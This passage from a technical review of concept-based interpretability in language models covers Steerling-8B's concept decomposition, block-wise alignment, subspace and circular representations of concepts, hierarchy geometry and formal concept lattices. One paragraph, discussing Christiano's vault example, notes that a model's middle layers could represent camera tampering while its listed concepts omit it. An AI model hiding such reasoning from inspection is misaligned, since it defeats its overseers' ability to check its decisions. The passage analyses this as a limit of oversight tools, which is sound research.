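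Guide Labs originally hoped to do without a residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design in which the output layer received only the two concept sums. Madsen and colleagues later compared designs with and without the residual in a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters in its main network. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations where guessing gives 25%, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. The concepts' share rose to 100% without the residual, but only because the output layer had no other input.

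This is a fairly direct test of completeness, and even 33,732 named concepts together with three times as many unnamed ones did not pass it. However, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, because training randomly suppressed the residual and so partly prepared the model to work without it.

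Madsen and colleagues mainly claim that interpretability improves with scale. They trained a series of smaller models, and all four of their measures tended to improve as training compute rose: accuracy on concept labels, separation of known from discovered concepts, the concepts' share of predictions, and the match between concepts' names and the tokens they promote. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that concept detection, which they measured differently, stayed flat as models grew.

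Madsen and colleagues then used the small models to predict the results for Steerling-8B. They made one set of predictions from computing power alone and another from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from parameters and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts' share of predictions (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
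| Match between names and tokens, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of known and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

They emphasise that the overlap was lower than predicted. It was lower than the prediction from computing power, but about two and a half times the prediction from parameters and text, which had fitted the small models better. The overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which none of the small-scale tests had shown. The trend is real within the range they tested, but it doesn't yet support confident forecasts for much larger models.

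The loss in ability seems modest. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The concept vectors and the networks that compute their weights make up about 4% of the parameters, and that fraction would shrink in a larger model with the same vocabulary.

### Whether the labels describe the computation

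If an inspector deletes one concept's term from the sum and keeps the other terms fixed, the token scores change by exactly the amount the decomposition predicts. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, therefore overstates its objection that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post responds to the company's announcement and reports no tests.

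A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. The decomposition would be exact even if the 33,732 known vectors were random, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so h̄ always equals h. The earlier version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that leakage can make a label incomplete even when the calculated contribution is correct, as when a latent labeled "sports" also carries information about gender.

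Steering experiments provide some evidence on this point. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the states in earlier layers and checked whether the text then expressed the concept. Before any special training, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the absence of such interventions in the model's training. Alternatively, the earlier layers may represent those concepts differently, and the vectors may describe only the final state.

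Further training, which directly rewarded the model for responding, raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Text quality was 1.06 on the same scale. Before this training, simply naming the concept in the prompt had given 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

The position of the concepts in the network limits what an inspector can learn from them. Madsen and colleagues' model divides up its state only after all 32 layers, and the company does not claim that the layers are understandable. If someone built Christiano and colleagues' vault model this way, its middle layers could represent tampering with the camera and use that to work out the footage, while the final state described only the footage. The list of concepts for each prediction could then be accurate without including the tampering.

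## Giving each concept a subspace, a block or a region

Sparse autoencoders and Steerling-8B both give a concept one direction and one number for how much of it a state contains. That suits "red" or "bone spur", which come in degrees, better than "colour" or "day of the week", because a colour takes about three numbers to specify and the days form a cycle. Some researchers therefore match a concept with something larger than a direction: a subspace (a plane, or its equivalent with more dimensions), a block of latent variables, or a region.

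### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the best-known version of this idea in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) summarises it. A quality dimension is a way things can be alike or different, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. A property such as "red" is a region within one domain. A full concept such as "apple" has regions in several domains, including a red region in the colour domain and a round region in the shape domain. The regions are convex, which means that any point between two points in a region is also in that region, so every shade between two shades of red is also red.

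Gärdenfors measures straight-line distance within each domain and adds up the distances across domains. Suppose two apples differ by 3 units in saturation, 4 in brightness and 2 in weight. They are √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart in colour, so the total distance is 5 + 2 = 7. Rotating the axes within a domain changes none of these distances, but mixing a colour axis with the weight axis would. Similarity judgements therefore depend on how dimensions are grouped into domains, but not on the choice of axes within a domain. This partly answers Fodor and Lepore's complaint that the dimensions of such spaces are arbitrary, although somebody still has to choose the domains.

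The theory takes the dimensions as given, and experts often have to craft them by hand. Bechberger and Kühnberger knew of no widely accepted set for shape. They proposed learning the dimensions with InfoGAN, an image generator that finds a few latent variables in unlabelled pictures. In earlier work on handwritten digits, such variables had matched digit type, rotation and stroke thickness. To keep colour out of the shape domain, they suggested training on shapes of a single colour or penalising correlation with the known colour dimensions. They did not test the plan, and penalising correlation would not stop colour information from leaking in through nonlinear relationships.

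### Matching block by block

Marconato and colleagues give a precise condition for matching groups with groups. In the simplest version of their naming game, each named latent responds to one factor. In the block-wise version, they divide both the concepts and the latents into groups that don't overlap, and require that

M_B = μ_B(G_B, N_B).

Here M_B is a block of latents, G_B is the one block of concepts that it depends on, and N_B is noise. The function μ_B, averaged over the noise, must be invertible, so that the latents in the block determine the values of the concepts in G_B. A person must also be able to predict how a change in the concepts will change the latents. Latents may mix concepts from the same block but not from different blocks.

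This helps when a person and a network describe the same thing with different coordinates. A person may describe an object's position by how far right and how far up it is, while a network records its distance from the centre and its angle. An object 3 units to the right and 4 up has distance 5 and angle 53 degrees. Moving it to the right changes both latents, so neither can be called "how far right", but together they can be called "position".

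If invertibility were the only requirement, a block could combine unrelated concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "nose shape" and "sky colour", where changing the nose might alter the latents for the sky. They would accept a map of positions that has been rotated and rescaled, but people may be unable to follow a more elaborate distortion, even if it loses no information. They leave the question of which transformations people can follow to user studies.

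Concepts in different blocks may still affect one another. In one example, the temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour. A network has one block with two latents for temperature, in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and another block with a latent for colour. Heating the metal changes all three latents, because the heat also changes the metal's colour, whereas painting it changes only the colour latent. The latents thus reproduce the causal link without sharing a block.

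This covers only changes to the metal itself. If an engineer overwrites the temperature latents, the colour latent may not change, because block-wise alignment does not require the network itself to link temperature to colour. Safe editing also requires that an intervention on the latents have the same consequences as the matching intervention in the person's picture of the world.

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to find such matches from labelled examples by fitting a separate regression for each concept. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of latents.

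### Concepts as affine subspaces

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) defines concepts as affine subspaces, which are flat sets such as lines and planes that need not pass through the origin. An atomic concept, such as redness, is a vector a, and its value in a state z is the dot product a·z. States with a redness of 0.8 therefore lie on a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. A larger concept combines several atomic concepts in a matrix A and requires that Az = b, where b lists their values. "Small dark red object", for example, sets one value for redness and another for size. In a three-dimensional latent space, each condition gives a plane, and the concept is the line where the planes meet. Real examples satisfy these equations only roughly, so the definition allows for noise.

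Suppose that researchers have several datasets, such as a general collection of images and others filtered for particular concepts. Rajendran and colleagues' main theorem is that, under mild assumptions, n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets are enough to recover n atomic concepts. Any two models that fit all the data must then assign the same value to every atom, apart from differences in the atoms' order, scale and zero point. Twelve datasets would be enough for ten atoms, even if the latent space had thousands of dimensions, because the method leaves the rest of the space unidentified. Earlier guarantees typically needed about as many datasets as the latent space has dimensions.

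They also applied the idea to truthfulness in the language model LLaMA. In preliminary tests, steering with a matrix instead of a single vector improved LLaMA's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are truthful.

However, the theorem assumes that the atoms are linearly independent. This demands less than a basis of all human concepts, since there are fewer atoms than concepts, but the counting argument still applies to the atoms, and someone has to choose them. The definition also requires concepts to be flat, so a concept can't consist of only the points on a circle, because any linear equations that hold for all those points also hold for the centre.

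### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles in the internal states of two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It tested them on calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 prompts about days (seven days by seven durations) and 144 about months (twelve months by twelve durations). In both models, the states for the starting day or month formed a circle, in calendar order, in the plane of the two directions along which they varied most.

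A plane suits this task because the seven days can be evenly spaced around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. Adding two days to Monday then means turning by 102.9 degrees, and adding one day to Sunday leads back to Monday. On a single axis numbered from 1 to 7, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. But one coordinate of the plane isn't always enough to identify the day. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62.

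A circle alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it. GPT-2, an older model, also has circles but does very badly on both tasks. A circle also doesn't show that every point on it means something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth curve through the seven average states for the days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the model's state along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the later layers and the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The stable areas extended inwards and outwards from the ring like seven spokes. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when they removed the day names from the possible outputs.

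They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. One candidate was the time of day, since late on Tuesday is close to Wednesday. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the days. Clock times moved a state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a state about as far as clock times did. When the day was uncertain, states moved mostly along the spokes. Nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages also left the gaps empty.

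This is good evidence that "Tuesday" corresponds to a region, but it counts against treating every point between two regions as an intermediate meaning, as is natural in a conceptual space. Other concepts may behave differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements for colour, temperature and age, and the model's answers changed smoothly when they moved its state along them. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) They also report smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday in a middle layer. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they steered close to the output.

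### Hierarchies and right angles

If one concept includes another, as "animal" includes "mammal", the two can't vary independently. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can still represent them in an orderly way. They studied only the final state, from which the output layer scores each token by a dot product. In their view, adding the "animal" vector to that state should make all animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They prove that if such vectors exist, the "animal" vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, and to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors.

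Animals, vertebrates and invertebrates give a small example in a plane:

animal = (1, 0), vertebrate = (1, 1), invertebrate = (1, −1).

Let the token "trout" have the vector (1, 1), "snail" (1, −1) and "stone" (0, 0). Adding the "animal" vector, (1, 0), to a state raises the scores of "trout" and "snail" by 1 each and leaves "stone" unchanged. Adding invertebrate − vertebrate, which is (0, −2), lowers "trout" by 2 and raises "snail" by 2. The vectors for "animal", "vertebrate" and "invertebrate" are not a basis, since "animal" is half the sum of the other two, but an inspector can still exchange one kind of animal for another without changing how strongly the state favours animals. This edit is better than subtracting "mammal" from the vector for "dog", which would represent a dog that is not a mammal.

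A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} then corresponds to a polytope (a solid with flat faces) with one corner for each member, which in this case is a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. They first rescaled the space so that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. They then fitted a vector for each synset to some of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means a word belongs to the concept and 0 means it doesn't, held-out words generally scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words no longer scored near 1.

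Right angles are easy to find in spaces with thousands of dimensions, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both the polytopes and the right angles are trivial for this reason. Park replied with further controls. Pairing concepts with random parents did not give right angles, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. Shuffled words did give them when the child's words were a subset of the parent's, which is more damaging because it means shared words can produce the effect without shared meaning. But when Park fitted parent and child to separate words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled words and remained for unshuffled ones. That seems to answer the objection for hierarchy. The polytopes have less support, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

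### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they used a linear map to approximate the computation that leads from the state for "Osaka" to the state for "Japan". Running the map backwards gave a vector for each parent concept, such as "Japan". They trained the map on some branches of a hierarchy and tested it on others, for example on Asia and Africa after training on the remaining continents. The predicted parent was the one whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's state.

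They also tried to change the model's answer, for example by subtracting the vector for France from the state for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, using averages of the children's states | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% |
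| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% |
| Persons | 89% | 47% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% |

The tests used only facts that the model already answered correctly, so errors such as placing dolphins among the fish come from the method or from information that isn't linear. Sakata and colleagues found that the hierarchical information occupied roughly 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand, in a different subspace for each domain but with a similar arrangement inside. This supports giving each domain a block and is compatible with giving each concept a direction, because "part of Japan" still has one vector within the subspace for locations.

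A model need not have any special mechanism for hierarchies to end up with this geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near one another in text. Suppose that four words have these co-occurrence scores:

| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
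|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bird | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector, in effect splits such a table into its main patterns, or eigenvectors. The strongest pattern, with strength 2, treats all four words alike. The next, with strength 1, contrasts plants with animals. The last two, each with strength 0.5, contrast flower with tree and bird with fish. Broad divisions therefore rank above fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this happens for any regular two-way tree in which the scores are positive and fall with distance, and they found the same order in word2vec and in the token vectors of Gemma 2B.

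In their account, the right angles that Park and colleagues reported are approximate and follow from word statistics. This is a plausible origin for the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the arrangement. The successful edits in the middle layers suggest that it does to some extent.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find the groups

Even if concepts occupy planes and curved surfaces, a dictionary of single directions could still represent them. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways. A small group of dictionary vectors may span the whole shape, with the same group active at every point on it. Or the vectors may tile the shape, each covering a different part, so that one is active for Monday and another for Tuesday. In real language models they mostly found a mixture, in which many redundant vectors are active together and some respond to unrelated things.

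They prove that an ideal sparse method will find the right group for a shape that fits in k dimensions if some k dictionary vectors span those dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and the absolute cosine between any two dictionary vectors is below 1/(2k − 1). This last condition is Donoho and Elad's limit in another form. For the circle of days, k is 2, so the absolute cosines must be below 1/3. For a subspace of 200 dimensions, like those Sakata and colleagues found, the limit is 1/399, or about 0.0025. Even random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap more than that, so the guarantee is of no use for subspaces of that size.

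This work also suggests why autoencoders with different random seeds learn different features. Many sets of vectors span the same plane, and many tilings cover the same circle, so a group of features may be stable even though its members are not. Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups by looking at which entries tend to be active together and which rarely are. In artificial data with 128 dimensions, this recovered the shapes they had put in. For real models, they consider such grouping the best option at present but unreliable, because too many entries respond to several things.

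### How large a block has to be

Blocks were meant to handle concepts that depend on one another, which single directions could not, by grouping them together, but it is not obvious where the grouping should stop. In the toy dictionary, a mother is a female parent and a daughter is a female child. Nothing can be a mother without being female, so if separate blocks have to vary freely, "mother" and "female" need the same block. "Daughter" joins them because it also depends on "female", and the definitions bring in "parent" and "child", so all five words share one block. In a full dictionary, such chains link many more words, and two concepts may exclude each other even without a chain, since nothing is both a dog and a theorem. The only exact division of a large vocabulary may therefore be a single block, and an inspector learns nothing from matching the whole vocabulary with the whole latent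 space.

But this follows only if blocks must be able to vary independently. Marconato and colleagues keep temperature and colour in separate blocks, although one affects the other, because each block of latents depends only on its own concepts. By that standard, "mother" and "female" could even have a latent each. The risk of ending up with a single block matters much more to someone who wants to edit every block separately than to someone who only wants to read them.

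Even reading concepts from a large block can take many labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues point out that if some invertible code links ℓ freely varying yes-or-no concepts to the latents, working out the code can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, compared with about ℓ if each concept has its own latent. For 12 concepts, that is up to 4,096 examples compared with about 12. Four known blocks of three concepts would need at most 4 × 8 = 32. Small blocks therefore need only a few more examples than single latents, while a block of a hundred concepts could be impossible to decode.

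The limited number of dimensions is a problem here too. If every domain needs 150 to 250 dimensions, a layer with 4,096 has room for only 16 to 27 domains with linearly independent subspaces. Beyond that number, some state in one subspace is a sum of states in the others. Sparsity may help, as it does for single directions, if few domains are active at once. Marconato and colleagues mention in passing that blocks could overlap, as the pairs xy, yz and xz do in three-dimensional space.

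Identifying a block may not tell us what the coordinates inside it mean. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, data from many tasks can determine a concept subspace but not the axes within it. Suppose a state has coordinates (1, 0) in a plane and a task gives them the weights (3, 4), so the prediction is 3. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the coordinates become (0, 1) and the weights (−4, 3), and the prediction is still 3. Nava and Wyart describe the same ambiguity in hierarchies. Since "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" were equally strong, an analysis may instead return two unnamed mixtures of them.

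The choice of axes doesn't affect a question such as "Which day is it?", because the answer depends only on where the state lies in the plane. It does matter when an inspector wants to isolate one concept within a block. She can use labelled examples to find the concept's direction, and Rajendran and colleagues' theorem gives the conditions under which the result is unique. The block narrows her search, but she still has all the difficulties of choosing and checking a single direction for the concept.

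### Whether approximate blocks are enough

Marconato and colleagues reply that alignment need not be perfect. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a small mismatch between a person's concept and a model's is unlikely to do much damage. Alignment also doesn't have to hold for every concept. If a model only sorts apples into ripe and unripe, it needs to match a person's concept of red but not her concept of blue. The amount of mismatch that is tolerable depends on the application.

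This is a reasonable reply, but it needs a measurement, and in 2023 they knew of no measure that suited concepts which depend on one another. Gupta and colleagues' work on weekdays gives a small example of what one could look like, with the day and the hour as the two blocks. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane of the days. Moving the state halfway to the next day along the ring barely changed the hour that the model predicted for, say, a train's departure. Moving it equally far in the direction that distinguishes late from early shifted the prediction by one to two hours. These two blocks are separate enough for reading and editing the hour.

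A convincing case for a whole vocabulary would repeat this test in both directions for many pairs of blocks, all chosen in advance. It would count only influence that the concepts themselves don't explain, so a link between hot metal and glowing wouldn't count against the model. It would also need a comparison with random blocks of the same size, since Park's shuffled words showed that the expected geometry can easily appear for the wrong reason. Days and hours are an easy pair to test, but warmth and empathy are harder because their vectors lie close together. If they shared a block, an inspector could see that a state contains one or the other, but not which.

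## Ordering concepts in a lattice

A concept lattice orders concepts from general to specific, so it can record that every mother is female but only some females are mothers. If "mother" and "female" merely share a block, an inspector learns only that they are connected. Researchers usually build a concept lattice with formal concept analysis, which the German mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s.

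### From a table to a lattice

The method starts from an incidence table, which shows which objects have which attributes:

| | Feathers | Flies | Swims | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | × | × | | × |
| Penguin | × | | × | × |
| Bat | | × | | |
| Salmon | | | × | × |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects A, its extent, with a set of attributes B, its intent. Let A′ be all the attributes that the objects in A share, and let B′ be all the objects that have every attribute in B. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A′ = B and B′ = A.

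Any set of objects leads to a formal concept. Sparrow and salmon, for example, share only the attribute of laying eggs. The penguin lays eggs too, so it joins them, and the three animals still share only that attribute. Mathematicians call this step closure. The table has 16 possible sets of objects, but closure turns them into just eight formal concepts:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| All four animals | No attributes |
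| Sparrow, penguin, salmon | Lays eggs |
| Sparrow, penguin | Feathers, lays eggs |
| Penguin, salmon | Swims, lays eggs |
| Sparrow, bat | Flies |
| Sparrow | Feathers, flies, lays eggs |
| Penguin | Feathers, swims, lays eggs |
| No animals | All four attributes |

The bat has no concept to itself, because the sparrow also has its only attribute.

One concept lies below another if its extent is part of the other's. The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both, and its extent is the set of objects they share. The meet of the feathered animals and the swimmers is the penguin. The join is the most specific concept above both, and its intent is the set of attributes they share. The join of the feathered animals and the swimmers has the intent "lays eggs". A join can cover more than the two extents combined. The feathered animals and the flying animals share no attribute,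 so their join covers all four animals, including the salmon.

### Dependence as information

Everything with feathers in this table also lays eggs. This dependence is a defect in a basis, because nobody can change "lays eggs" to "no" while leaving "feathers" at "yes". In the lattice, this is why the concept for feathers lies below the concept for eggs.

If the four attributes varied freely, all 16 combinations of them would be intents, and the resulting 16-concept lattice would show no relationships between the attributes. Three rules hold in the actual table, and all its other regularities follow from them. "Feathers entail eggs" excludes four of the 16 combinations, "swimming entails eggs" excludes two more, and "flying and eggs together entail feathers" excludes another two. The remaining eight are the intents listed above.

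These rules hold for the table, but some are false of animals in general. If we add a dolphin, which swims but lays no eggs, the second rule disappears and the lattice grows to nine concepts. Mistakes have the same effect, so if somebody wrongly records that penguins don't lay eggs, feathers no longer entail eggs. The table also has one entry for each combination of object and attribute, so it can't show who is whose parent unless its rows are pairs of people.

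As with a dictionary's grounding set, a few attributes can define many concepts. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a choice of values for some features, with the others left open. A cannonball is black, round and heavy, and can be in any position. The paper's example has five colours, four shapes, three weights and five positions. Since each feature can also be left open, these 17 values give 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 concepts.

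Clark and colleagues assume that a network has already learned a space in which each feature has its own dimension or subspace. Their lattice therefore depends on something close to one latent per feature.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) linked formal concept analysis to language models without relying on human-defined concepts. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, goes further and proposes that the latent spaces of such models contain concept lattices. Each attribute m has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ. An object g, whose state is v_g, has the attribute if

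v_g · dₘ ≥ τₘ.

The states that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces for all its attributes overlap. Each extra attribute adds a condition, so more specific concepts have smaller regions.

The four animals fit into a plane. Put the sparrow at (1, 1), the penguin at (−1, 1), the bat at (1, −1) and the salmon at (−1, −1), and use these directions and thresholds:

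| Attribute | Direction | Threshold | Sparrow | Penguin | Bat | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swims | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Feathers | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lays eggs | (−1, 1) | −2/3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Comparing each reading with its threshold reproduces the incidence table. So two dimensions are enough to represent four attributes and eight concepts, although four directions in a plane can't be a basis.

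However, the ordering holds only for the animals in the table. The point (2, 0.5) would represent a feathered animal that lays no eggs, because its feathers reading of 0.5 is above the threshold and its eggs reading of −1.5 is below it. One half-space lies inside another only if both have the same direction, so an entailment between attributes with different directions can always fail somewhere in the space. An inspector who edits a state can end up at such a point, just as she could by subtracting "mammal" from the state for a dog.

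### Tests on WordNet

Xiong tested the hypothesis on five domains of WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. Together they contain 21,363 objects, ranging from 1,009 in events to 7,704 in plants. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so the language model GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 for each domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and labelled whether each object had each attribute. This produced about 2.7 million yes-or-no labels, which Xiong treated as correct.

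Each object's vector was an average of the model's final states for its synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". Xiong calculated an attribute's direction from the difference between the average states of objects with and without the attribute, adjusted for how the states vary. The threshold was halfway between the two groups' average values along this direction.

The first test was whether these directions and thresholds recover the tables. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted attributes that are right) with recall (the share of true attributes that the method finds). The brackets show the scores of two baselines, one using average states and one random.

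| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 (63.7, 45.3) | 83.2 (50.1, 45.3) | 81.8 (62.0, 45.0) |
| Plants | 82.4 (63.3, 47.3) | 83.2 (51.3, 47.3) | 81.7 (61.4, 47.5) |
| Food | 80.1 (68.1, 46.4) | 80.0 (51.2, 46.3) | 78.2 (62.1, 45.5) |
| Events | 71.5 (63.9, 48.6) | 71.4 (52.2, 47.8) | 69.7 (56.5, 49.0) |
| Cognition | 75.0 (68.4, 50.1) | 75.4 (56.3, 50.1) | 74.1 (63.3, 49.3) |

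The second test was whether the states reveal which concepts include which, with WordNet's own hierarchy as the standard:

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 77.1 (66.7, 47.3) | 75.1 (63.4, 50.6) | 72.1 (64.9, 49.3) |
| Plants | 70.4 (63.8, 47.6) | 71.4 (60.9, 49.5) | 57.1 (60.5, 48.2) |
| Food | 75.4 (55.7, 33.3) | 75.6 (50.6, 39.1) | 62.0 (54.8, 33.3) |
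| Events | 68.3 (59.1, 50.2) | 65.6 (55.6, 49.9) | 61.8 (55.0, 49.2) |
| Cognition | 69.6 (56.8, 49.8) | 66.4 (53.4, 49.5) | 61.1 (52.6, 48.8) |

Xiong's method beat both baselines in every case except plants in Mistral, where the average-state baseline was better at finding inclusions. In every model, attribute recovery was weaker for events and cognition than for the three physical domains. Xiong suggests that abstract concepts depend on more complicated attributes, which models encode less directly. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did modestly better on physical domains and much better on abstract ones.

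The second test is more informative because it uses WordNet's hierarchy, which people wrote, while the first measures agreement with GPT-4o. But the second test still uses directions fitted to GPT-4o's labels. A useful control would be to predict WordNet's hierarchy from GPT-4o's tables alone. If that worked equally well, the hierarchy found in the second test might come from the labels.

### How Xiong measures inclusion

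An exact lattice is fragile, because a single exception destroys an entailment. Suppose a table contains 100 birds and each egg label is right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right, so that feathers still entail eggs, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With attribute scores around 80, an exact lattice would lose most of its entailments, so Xiong uses a graded score instead. For each concept, Xiong computes a profile of its readings on all the attributes, and then scores how well A fits inside B by

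Σ φ(B's reading) × σ(A's reading) / Σ φ(B's reading).

Both sums run over the attributes. The function σ turns a reading into a number between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B.

The score is useful for ranking pairs of concepts, but it isn't a degree of inclusion in any ordinary sense. Xiong scales every profile to length one, so with 100 attributes a typical reading is about 0.1. If half of a concept's readings are 0.1 and half are −0.1, it scores 0.502 for inclusion in itself and 0.498 for inclusion in a concept with exactly the opposite profile.

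Judging pairs one at a time also doesn't test whether the judgements form an order. If a dog is a canine and a canine is a mammal, a dog has to be a mammal. If, for example, 77% of judgements were right and the errors were independent, all three of these judgements would be right only 46% of the time.

The tests of meets and joins are harder to accept. Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts from each domain and ranked candidates for their meet and join, and the method ranked WordNet's answers higher than either baseline did. But it takes the smaller of the two concepts' readings on each attribute for a meet and the larger for a join, which is the reverse of what a lattice requires. For example, the penguin is the meet of the feathered animals and the swimmers, and it has every attribute that either group has. Xiong's own geometric definition of a meet also combines the attributes of both concepts.

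The examples are also puzzling. The top candidates for the meet of "dog" and "wolf" include "terrier" and "beagle", which are kinds of dog but not kinds of wolf. The top candidates for the join of "eagle" and "falcon" include "wingspan" and "sky". These words are clearly related to the inputs, but that isn't enough to show that the two operations work as meet and join.

### Why the existence theorem proves little

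Xiong also proves that thresholded attribute directions always produce a complete lattice, in which every set of concepts has a meet and a join. As Xiong notes in the proof, this is a standard result of formal concept analysis once the thresholds have turned the readings into a table. It therefore also holds for random directions and badly chosen thresholds. In the plane of animals, raising the threshold for eggs from −2/3 to 1 would make the penguin the only egg-layer. The result would still be a lattice, with seven concepts, but laying eggs would entail having feathers and swimming.

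*Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) makes a table from the last hidden layer of each of 24 image networks, with two attributes for every neuron, "above the threshold" and "not above it". To test how much information survived, Hirth and Hanika assigned each of 100,000 images to the class with the most similar pattern of weights and compared the result with the network's own answer. For DenseNet201, the two agreed 97.2% of the time with the original activations and 0.0% after thresholding, although the thresholded table still has a lattice. For EfficientNet-B7, agreement fell only from 98.5% to 95.7%.

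Hirth and Hanika attribute the difference mainly to the activation function, the last step in computing a neuron's output. DenseNet201's function never outputs negative numbers, so a threshold at zero separates its activations poorly. The evidence for Xiong's hypothesis is therefore the moderate match with WordNet.

### Attributes need directions too

Xiong describes a simpler, canonical form of the lattice in which every threshold is zero. It exists if some point c lies on all the boundaries, so that c · dₘ = τₘ for every attribute. Subtracting c from every state then makes all the boundaries pass through the origin. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, such a point exists whatever the thresholds. In the plane of animals, no such point exists because the boundaries for flying and feathers meet only at (0, 0), where the eggs reading is 0 instead of the required −2/3.

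Linear independence, which is part of the definition of a basis, thus returns as a requirement on the attributes, but a mild one. The attributes needn't span the space, and the lattice exists without the canonical form. Independence isn't strictly necessary for that form either. For example, lowering the threshold for feathers to −2/3 puts the point (0, −2/3) on all four boundaries and leaves the table unchanged. Xiong's five domains have 596 attributes in total, so a layer with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for independent directions.

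Assuming that each attribute has its own direction is more demanding, because it again requires choosing directions, checking them and separating those that overlap. In a plot of Xiong's animal attributes, "eat grasses" and "eat plants" lie close together, as expected, since eating grasses entails eating plants.

Xiong also warns that cyclic concepts, such as months, may not fit. A direction and a threshold can pick out a single day on the circle of weekdays, but a lattice of seven such attributes would not show that Tuesday comes after Monday.

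### How many concepts a lattice can have

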